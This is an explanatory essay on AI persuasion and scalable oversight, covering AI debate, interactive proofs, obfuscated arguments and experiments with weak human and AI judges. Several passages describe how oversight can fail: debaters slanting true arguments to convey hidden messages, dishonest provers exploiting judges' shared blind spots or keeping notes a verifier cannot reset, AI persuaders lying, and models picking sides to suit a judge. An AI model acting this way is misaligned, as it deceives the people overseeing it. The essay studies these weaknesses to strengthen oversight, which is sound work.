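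In practice, persuaders who are free to lie seldom seem to mislead people with true statements alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports false statements in 51 per cent of AI persuaders' conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37 per cent. The figures for human persuaders were 49 and 25 per cent. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. Misleading but true statements may be hard to police, because the raters who labelled the conversations, both human and AI, agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else.

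### Hidden aims in honest debate

Choosing which true reasons to present would matter more to a persuader who could not get away with lying. In AI debate, a proposed safeguard, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, in the hope that false claims will lose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true arguments the winner uses. If a bridge is unsafe, a debater may be able to show this in several ways. A debater that also wants to blame the damage on neglected maintenance can choose evidence that hints at it. The judge then reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also forms an unexamined impression about maintenance.

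Holland and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. A debater can slant its statements within the margin of error that the rules tolerate and hardly affect its chance of winning. Larger slants are riskier because the opponent can catch them. Each small slant conveys very little, but over many rounds they can add up to a lot of information about the hidden matter. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues would let the opponent challenge a persistent lean over several rounds, even if no single statement was slanted enough to challenge. This makes more work for the judge and addresses only the kind of slanting they studied.

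They measure how much the debate reveals about the hidden matter, whether or not the judge believes it or even notices it. So the proof shows that honest debate leaves room for a second message, but not that the message would persuade anyone. The hint about maintenance might also be true and worth knowing. But the other debater has little reason to contest a point that can't change the verdict, so the judge may hear only one side of it.

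### Rivals, disclosure and the need to select

An obvious remedy for one-sided selection is a second speaker with different interests. In the prosecutor's case, a defence lawyer could order a DNA test and clear the 30 innocent people whom the crude test implicated. Wu and Ye's experiment, *Competition in Persuasion*, offers some evidence that competition helps. A lone sender used a noisy signal, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's model predicts, and receivers followed it. Two competing senders together revealed more. According to the model in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a listener who can choose which speaker to deal with gets the whole benefit of the information if the speakers are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences.

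But Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in a theoretical paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, conclude that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. Rivals are certain to reveal at least as much as they would in collusion only if each can alone produce any more informative outcome that the whole group could, whatever the others do. A defence lawyer who can't afford the DNA test doesn't meet this condition, and neither would most human experts arguing against a much more capable AI system.

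Kamenica also describes a model in which a shopper visits one seller after another. If each seller can see what the shopper already believes, as a website might by using cookies, and can coordinate its evidence with what the others show, every seller reveals only what it would have revealed with no competitors. Rivals with similar aims and good information about their audience may therefore add very little to what the audience learns.

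Another remedy is to require speakers to disclose more. Anna could tell Bob the facts about fetal development and explain why she thinks they don't matter. But a duty to disclose would not help Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, because the prosecutor already reports every result and she already knows his motive. She is harmed because he never ordered a better test, so she would need a rule requiring him to investigate. And an adviser who knows far more than its listener can take in could disclose an awkward fact but bury it among thousands of others. Breakey counts that as rational manipulation too, if the speaker puts the fact in the fine print in order to suppress it.

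Disclosing the speaker's aim takes much less time. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that AI systems can present information selectively and that someone may have instructed them to persuade. A more specific version told participants which side the AI system was trying to persuade them to take. As the title indicates, the intervention offered some protection. But a listener who knows that a speaker is biased still doesn't know what the speaker has left out.

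Some people reply that speakers always have to select what to say, so selection can't be wrong in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to think more about health and less about taste, but few people would object to them for that reason. Breakey accepts much of this, and agrees that a speaker with little time can fairly give her strongest arguments and leave out the objections. If Anna had skipped the facts about fetal development only because she thought they would waste time, she would not have been manipulating Bob. Lawyers, salespeople and politicians can also fairly argue for one side, because their listeners expect this and can look elsewhere for the other.

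These excuses have limits. As with the passenger in the crowded subway car, a speaker who has to leave something out need not leave out the facts that would change the listener's mind. Breakey adds that in a long or repeated conversation, the speaker eventually has a chance to mention the missing fact. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse for an AI adviser that talks to someone every day. The adviser also can't excuse an omission on the grounds that it is a known advocate, unless the person understands that it is arguing for a side. Most people who ask such a system for advice presumably think it is simply trying to help.

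## The case that checking can stand in for understanding

A person with a far more capable adviser can try to follow its arguments or judge its honesty, but both get harder as the capability gap widens. Computer scientists have worked out another option, which is to check a claim without following how anyone arrived at it. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a 300-digit number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give that number. The result does not depend on whether whoever proposed the factors is honest.

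### Provers and verifiers

Most claims don't come with such convenient evidence, but a verifier can often get better evidence by asking questions. In an interactive proof, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, a prover tries to convince a verifier with little computing time that a claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie, but the verifier can choose its questions at random.

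*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a proof needs two properties. The first is completeness, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. The second is soundness, which means that no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability.

The phrase "no cheating prover" covers even provers far more intelligent than any that exist. The same bound on false acceptances applies however intelligent the prover is, so greater capability gives it no extra power to get a false claim accepted. Greater capability does help a prover discover and prove more true claims. If people acted only on claims that had passed such checks, a more capable agent could steer them further by being right more often, but not by lying more skillfully.

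Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also faced a limit that he couldn't raise, however clever he was, but half of the people he convicted were innocent. A verifier can usually make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the check.

### Checking a matrix product

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in 1977. Suppose an engineer has two matrices, *A* and *B*, each a table of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. An AI system gives her a third matrix, *C*, which is supposed to be the product *AB*. Computing the product herself by the ordinary method would take 1,000 multiplications for each of its million entries, or a billion in all.

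Instead, she tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down a column of zeros and ones, *r*. She multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the result. She also multiplies *C* by *r* and compares the two answers. If *C* is right, they always agree, because *A*(*Br*) equals (*AB*)*r*.

If *C* is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row *j* and column *k*. The two answers then differ in row *j* by

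(*Dr*)ⱼ = *D*ⱼₖ*r*ₖ + (terms that don't involve *r*ₖ).

If she has tossed every coin except the one for *r*ₖ, the other terms are fixed, and changing *r*ₖ from 0 to 1 changes the total by *D*ⱼₖ. At most one of the two values can therefore make the total zero, so a wrong product passes at most half the time. If she repeats the check ten times with new coin tosses, the probability that a wrong product passes all ten checks is at most 1/1,024.

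For each check, she multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes at most three million multiplications. Ten checks take at most 30 million, or 3 per cent of the work of computing the product.

The AI system has to hand over *C* before she tosses the coins that determine *r*, and it must not be able to predict the tosses. If it knew *r* in advance, it could easily design a wrong matrix that passed. She has to understand why the check works, which takes a little algebra, but she doesn't need to know how the AI system found the product.

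### How much a verifier can check

This kind of checking works for a very wide range of problems. Adi Shamir published the main theorem in 1992, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises it. A verifier with a modest amount of time can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. "Modest" and "reasonable" mean that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

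One such problem is determining which player would win a game of Go under perfect play, given a limit on the number of moves. A direct search on a large board could take longer than the age of the universe. But a sufficiently powerful prover could make the verifier almost certain of the answer without teaching it to play any better.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, since the verifier learns that the claim is true and nothing else. In a standard example, a man who can't tell red from green has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that they differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would get ten answers right in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. If she does get ten right, he can be confident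 that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

The man has not learned why the claim is true, but he understands why a liar would have failed the test. So he does have a reason he can grasp, though it is about the test rather than the colours.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether people could check AI systems in this way. Suppose an AI system concludes from confidential medical records that an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to be sure the conclusion is right without seeing the records. But it takes a doctor to judge whether the records support the conclusion, and the employer can't ask a doctor to do that without having the records.

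Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can work for every problem of this kind, even if the verifier is allowed to spend much longer checking the work than it took to do. A method becomes possible if the doctor digitally signs each answer, because the AI system can then prove that it holds the right signed answers without revealing them. The employer still has to trust the doctor to sign only genuine answers, so checking reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it.

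### Two provers and a judge

Relying on human judgement can make a claim hard to check even when nothing is secret. Shamir's theorem covers claims with precise mathematical definitions, but whether a contract says what its parties intended depends on how people read it. A verifier can ask someone to judge a clause but can't break that judgement down into algebra. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, such as a human judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the intuition in *How to Avoid Debate*. If the answer depends on a great many separate judgements, and a mistake in any of them could change it, the verifier has to repeat them all.

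A second prover can help by telling the verifier where to look. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one said the most useful true things, and each system tries to win.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her figures have to add up to 169, so at least one must be wrong. She gives 95 for the lower half, which is correct, and 74 for the upper half, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half. She splits it again, giving 37 primes from 501 to 750, which is correct, and 37 from 751 to 1,000, which is again one too many. Bob picks that range, and so on. After ten rounds at most, only one number remains,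 say 951, and Alice has to insist that it is prime. The judge adds up its digits, gets 15, and knows it is divisible by three.

The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. Doubling the range would add only one round. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have won, because she could have given a correct figure for every range he picked.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in ordinary language, of a debate moving down a tree of claims. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function gives the wrong result for a particular input. The coder defends the result line by line. The reviewer disputes one line, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's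 servers run a different version. The judge can check which version the servers run without understanding the program.

In both cases the judge sees a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if each debater chose the best available moves. With perfect debaters, a judge with modest time can again reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This theorem, unlike Shamir's, still holds when the answer depends on black-box human judgements.

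Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. Even if it is true, the winner still chooses which true arguments to use, and so could have the hidden aims that Holland and colleagues describe.

### Errors that nobody can find

A dishonest argument can be very hard to refute when a debater knows it is wrong but not where the error is. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges, and in *Debate update* they call it "obfuscated arguments".

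Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and neither can factor a number that large. Bob runs a quick test that shows it is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice argues that it is prime because it has no factor between 2 and some number *X*, and none between *X* and its square root. A number that isn't prime always has a factor in one of those ranges, so at least one of her claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which. If he always could, he could find a factor by halving the range over and over. If he guesses, he will almost certainly guess wrong at some point and dispute a true claim.

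Bob can also defend his test with a proof that it is reliable. But Alice can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, though she can't say where. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's is wrong at some unknown point.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking his proof. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, where they could construct false arguments that they saw no way to distinguish from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She uses it to support her answer, then defends it with further subclaims chosen the same way. After enough steps, she almost certainly has some false premises to build on, but neither she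 nor her opponent knows which ones are false.

They conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a fatal flaw in it. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and a judge has time to check 100 at random. If a single wrong step ruins the argument, she has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 5 per cent of its steps are wrong, her chance of finding a mistake in a failed argument is at least 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

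Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. An experienced physician may rightly sense that a patient is about to get much worse because he resembles hundreds of earlier patients in ways she can't describe. If much of what a very capable agent knows is like this, people who insist on checking everything will miss a lot of good advice.

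### Ways round the problem

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent objects to a step, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

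The drawback is the amount of writing required. A programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before anyone questioned it. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an AI system's reasoning may be quite short even when a version that humans could judge would be too long to produce.

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, keeps the short walk down the tree. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives each one a probability instead of saying which is false. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether his figure for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. For the 600-digit number, Bob could give each of her two claims a 50 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably say which figure is too low. Bob wins if neither of them can find the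 flaw.

This makes it easy for Bob to defeat some correct arguments too. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and Bob gives each an independent 99 per cent chance of being true. The conclusion then has only a 37 per cent chance, and Alice would struggle to show that any single figure should have been 100. The guarantee for true claims therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not greatly affect the conclusion. The 2025 version defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in its main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

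Completeness depends on stability, but soundness does not. A true claim may fail if every manageable argument for it is delicate, but using a delicate argument doesn't help a false claim succeed. This asymmetry seems right for people who fear being misled, although it excludes many good arguments. Long mathematical proofs, for example, are delicate because one bad step can ruin them. However, a computer can check a proof that somebody has written in a formal language.

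Chen and colleagues object to debate because it needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. That is a lot to assume when the worry is that no powerful AI system can be trusted. Their protocols use a single prover and avoid repeating every judgement by assuming, in most cases, that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. Spot checks then work for the same reason as in the 10,000-step argument. Chen and colleagues think the assumption is natural because people make mistakes anyway, and a result that one mistake could overturn would not mean much.

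Guan and colleagues check an AI system's answers by resetting it between questions. Whoever runs the system can save its state, ask a question, then restore that state before asking another, so the system can't fit its new answer to earlier ones, as a lying human adviser could. In one test, they checked computations that consulted a simple digit-recognition program up to 67 million times. The verifier typically had to consult that program only about 76 times, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. The guarantee fails if the AI system can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

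Their method also avoids cryptography. Some of Chen and colleagues' more efficient protocols are sound only against provers that can't solve certain hard mathematical problems, and a far more capable prover might solve them. In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the time needed to solve some logic problems. Guan and colleagues cite that work as a reason to doubt that oversight should rest on unproven assumptions about what is hard. The claim that a stronger prover gains no extra power is therefore safest for methods like Freivalds' check, which don't assume any problem is too hard for the prover.

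### Reviewers who make mistakes

The engineer with the matrices might also get her sums wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who reviews an AI system's claim through a series of checks and sometimes makes mistakes. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the reviewer does it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the reviewer bungles, so its chance of passing any one check is at most

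1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check. A false claim therefore passes *n* checks with probability at most [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]ⁿ, and a true claim passes them with probability at least *c*ⁿ if the AI system always answers adequately. The figures below are for Freivalds' check, where *q* is 1/2, and a reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Number of checks | Chance that a false product passes them all, at most | Chance that a true product passes them all, at least |
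|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0003% | 36% |

More checks are not always better, because each one gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. A long review may also leave less time and attention for each check. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a reviewer checking claimed products of 20-by-20 matrices wants to accept a false product at most 5 per cent of the time and reject a true one at most 10 per cent of the time. Under their model, five checks meet both targets, while four would accept too many false products and six might reject too many true ones.

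Multiplying the matrices directly, with the same total effort, misses the first target. The method is exact, but in the model the reviewer has a 6 per cent chance of making a mistake in such a demanding calculation. These figures come from assumptions about effort and attention, and Zhang and colleagues did not test any people.

The drawback of extra checks comes partly from the rule that a single failure ends the review. A reviewer who found a mismatch in Freivalds' check could redo the arithmetic before rejecting the product, since a correct product always passes if the arithmetic is done right.

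Random checks are much less useful when an error stays in one place. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as not booking a speaker for two sessions at once, and it breaks one of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1 per cent chance of picking the broken one. If she does each check correctly 90 per cent of the time, she needs 332 random checks to get the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent. She would do better to go through all 100 requirements once.

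Freivalds' check does better because it mixes all the entries in a row into one sum, so an error anywhere has at least an even chance of showing up. Other proof systems spread errors out in more elaborate ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1990s theorem showing that a prover can encode the solution to a problem so that a verifier learns something useful about whether it is correct by reading just three randomly chosen bits of the encoding, but nobody knows how to encode a business plan this way.

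### Blind spots

A reviewer who makes mistakes at random is much safer than one who always makes the same mistake. If three judges each independently get 1 per cent of questions wrong, a majority of them will be wrong on about 3 questions in 10,000. If all three are wrong on the same 1 per cent, the majority is no better than any one of them. A dishonest prover who knew which questions those were could build an argument entirely from them, and the judges might then be wrong nearly every time.

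This seriously threatens the idea that soundness makes the prover's intelligence irrelevant. A more capable prover can't improve its odds against coin tosses, but it may be much better at finding out what people get wrong. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires *c* to hold after every possible conversation with every possible prover, including one that gives only accurate answers but presents them in a way that makes the reviewer more likely to get the check wrong. A company that found its users did 95 per cent of checks correctly on average would not have shown that *c* holds in all these cases.

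Irving and colleagues worried about a similar problem, which psychologists call belief bias. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice starts with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have to rely on premises that both debaters know are true but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or keeping to questions that people are known to judge well. Using several judges helps only if they don't share the bias.

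A protocol can also work perfectly and still confirm a falsehood. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal work on debate and single-prover protocols defines correct answers by human judgement. Such a protocol can guarantee at most the answer people would reach if they judged every step themselves. In 1700, it might well have confirmed that bleeding a patient was a good treatment for fever.

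### Claims that are hard to check at all

To check a claim in any of these ways, people need a definite question and a test that a false answer would probably fail. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover preferences, creative work, contested judgements, or claims for which evidence is unavailable. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether she should take a better job abroad and leave her elderly father behind. She can check what it says about salaries and the price of flights, but checking each step of its advice may not show that it gave her father too little weight.

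A second AI system could usefully point out considerations that the first left out. But Irving and colleagues concede that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. A judge whose first moral reaction is wrong may not be open to argument, and the debate may not end in a simple fact that settles the question.

Long-range forecasts are different. They do turn out true or false, but usually too late to help. If an AI system predicts that a pension reform will still be affordable in forty years, people can check its data, its arithmetic and whether its model fits the past, but not whether the next forty years will resemble the past in the ways that matter. Barak and Edelman doubted that AI would gain much of an advantage at this kind of prediction. If they are wrong, an AI system might forecast very well but be unable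 to prove it.

Maria's house on the hill falls somewhere in between. The warning that the hillside will collapse within five years is a forecast, but it rests on measurements and well-understood physics. Her adviser might be able to break the argument into small steps and let a rival challenge the weakest one. Maria might then only have to check whether a rock sample came from the right hill. That would give her better grounds than trust in the adviser, without ten years of studying geology. But if the adviser judged the hillside the way an experienced physician recognises a dying patient, there might be no such steps to check.

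## Do weaker judges reach the truth when stronger AI systems argue before them?

If a rival challenged the argument about the hill, Maria's adviser would respond, and she would have to decide which of them was right. The debate would help her only if true arguments tend to look better than false ones to a judge who could not have found the answer herself. Irving and colleagues' case for AI debate depends on this assumption, which researchers have since tested.

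If true arguments have this advantage, judges should get more accurate as debaters get more capable. Without it, more capable debaters make both the lie and its refutation more convincing, and a judge choosing between two answers may do no better than guessing.

### Stories the judge had not read

Julian Michael described the usual design of the early experiments in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story, but the debaters can show verified quotations from it. For comparison, other judges hear a single adviser, called a consultant, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time, the same as by guessing.

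The first results were disappointing. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when skilled human debaters could read a story hidden from the judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters. Their judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive, as one would expect if truth has an advantage.

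But hiding a text from the judge gives the honest debater an advantage that may not exist elsewhere. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak, and one debater quotes the line in which the mate tells him. The quotation gives the judge the fact she lacked, she can see at once that it settles the matter, and the other debater can't forge a quotation in reply. But when a judge has the whole problem in front of her and can't solve it, no single line will settle it unless she can see why that line matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate helps less when judges can read the passage themselves. This suggests that the debaters had partly been finding evidence for the judges, not only helping them weigh it.

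*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI systems as judges. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, those who heard a debate did not consistently do better than those who answered the question on their own. By the end of 2024, there was good evidence that debate could convey hidden facts to a judge, but only weak evidence that it could make up for a difference in reasoning ability.

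### Human judges and ten technologies

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people in all. They had written 100 pairs of statements about ten technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. One statement in each pair was true.

A participant assigned to supersonic aircraft first said whether humans had ever built planes that could fly faster than sound. She then chose between two more specific statements and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. One statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for research into them but gave up because they seemed unworkable. She chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Asking for people's beliefs first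 let the researchers see who changed their minds and in which direction. They also kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal.

Among the 92 people who judged the same statements before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 who talked with a consultant instead, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so some of its gain might only reflect a first score that was low by chance. The final scores alone would not be convincing evidence of a difference in groups this small.

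The changes of mind are more informative. Two further groups read debates and gave their answers before going on to a discussion, so there are four groups to compare. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report imply these counts:

| What people read | People | Began right, switched to wrong | Began wrong, switched to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
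| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 7 of 66 (11%) | 21 of 61 (34%) |
| Debate, before a discussion with AI systems | 105 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 18 of 52 (35%) |
| Consultant | 80 | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In all three debate groups, people who started with the right answer switched less often than those who started with the wrong one. This is direct evidence that true arguments had an advantage, since both would have switched equally often if the debates had merely confused people. However, only the first group's gain in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

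With a consultant they had none. The consultant defended the false statement about half the time, and people seem to have followed it either way. More than two in five changed their answer after a short exchange, compared with about a quarter of those who read debates. Their average confidence also rose more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 among debate readers. This favours the view that a capable speaker can steer people with reasons they understand over the view that listeners' vigilance protects them. However, these people knew little about the topics, so they had few beliefs to check the consultant's claims against.

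The debate results favour the view that checking can stand in for understanding, but less strongly than they first appear to, because participants mostly lacked facts. In one debate about the 1970s ban, the debater on the true side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A reader needs no special skill to see why that matters. The opponent replied that no government can ban something that doesn't work yet, which is clever but doesn't answer the point about Concorde. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, their experiment is more like the ones with hidden stories than like a test of judges who reason less well than the debaters.

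The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts check them, and the questions required no long chains of reasoning. People who started with a false general belief improved from 20 to 44 per cent correct, so most still chose the wrong statement. In a separate group of 89 people, the final question was about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent on the first claim before the debate. They may have learned something general, but the difference could also be chance.

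Combining several people's judgements gave the best results. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards, and calculated from their existing answers how each group would have voted. The group members never met. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Simple majority voting reached 62.5 per cent, a difference of only two groups. When people did talk the debate over with each other, their accuracy did not measurably improve, going from 63 to 62 per cent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

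Confidence was still a useful guide to accuracy. Judgements that people made with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judgements in that analysis. But only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident, so relying on them alone would leave most questions undecided.

### Arguing for what one believes

The copy of Claude that defended the false statement presumably knew enough to tell that it was false. If AI systems argue less well for things they don't believe, then the true side in these debates had an advantage partly because its debater believed what it was arguing. A debater that sincerely believed a false statement would not have that handicap.

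Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They counted a model as believing something if it kept giving the same answer when they repeated and reworded the question. All four models answered 145 of the 300 questions consistently. The models then debated each other before a less capable AI judge, arguing both sides of each question, and won more often when defending their own opinion.

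However, when another AI system compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the ones against the model's own opinion as better, especially in clarity and relevance. The judge in the debates may have favoured sincere arguments because it shared the debaters' opinions, since companies train these models on similar text.

When the researchers described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's opinion and let the model choose which side to argue, it tended to choose the one that would suit the judge. So even if AI systems argue better for what they believe, a judge can't assume that they believe what they're arguing. The study also can't show that truth has an advantage, because its questions had no agreed answers.

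### AI judges and panels of AI judges

AI systems would have to judge most debates, because people are too slow and expensive to judge millions of them. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent, a drop almost certainly too large to be chance.

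The stronger judges had little room to improve because they already knew most of the facts, so the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. With false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from about 4 to 20 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13 to 8 per cent. With true beliefs, Claude rose from 91 to 93 per cent. Debate seems to have pushed Claude further towards the belief it started with. But the instructions told judges both to answer from their assigned point of view and to revise it if given strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept a false belief may just have been giving more weight to the first instruction.

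Carro and colleagues also put AI judges into panels, had them discuss the debate, and found that wrong positions were sometimes more persuasive than right ones. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for a judge who alone had the wrong answer. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5 per cent of the time and wrong answers 8.6 per cent of the time.

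The pattern reversed in panels made up of different models with different assigned personalities, so the results don't show that lies are generally easier to defend. In those panels, minority judges with the right answer gave it up less often than those with the wrong one (11.1 against 27.8 per cent in panels of seven). Even in the identical panels of three, the difference could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for how confident the judges were. Carro and colleagues also mention that judges with false beliefs may have committed to them more firmly. The clearest pattern was conformity, since judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority. The panels support the worry that several judges are no better than one if they share the same blind spots, but they are weaker evidence on whether truth wins debates.

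### Judges who check and judges who summarise

In experiments published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing a gap in reasoning ability. One AI system wrote a computer program or tried to solve a visual puzzle by inferring a rule from examples. A critic then said whether the answer was right and why. A weaker AI system, which could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, there was no critic and the first system defended its answer.

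This comparison is fairer than the one in the earlier consultancy experiments because nobody was assigned an answer to defend, so the consultant never had to argue for one it would have rejected.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much debate added to that score compared with consultancy.

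| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
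| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The first row is perhaps the best evidence so far on the disputed point. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet debate made it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two judges that gained nothing from debate could each solve more than half of the problems in their own tasks. The tasks differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but a judge can evidently benefit from an argument about an answer it couldn't have found itself.

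Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checks what the critic says. They reviewed a sample of transcripts to see whether judges worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The three judges that benefited from debate nearly always did, with or without a critic. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one, because it had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

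That supports the view that checking can stand in for understanding, as long as the judge does check. It also partly supports the view that understanding limits influence, because a judge that couldn't or didn't check gained nothing from a smarter critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June 2026 update, added mathematics problems and described the condition as a capability threshold the judge must reach.

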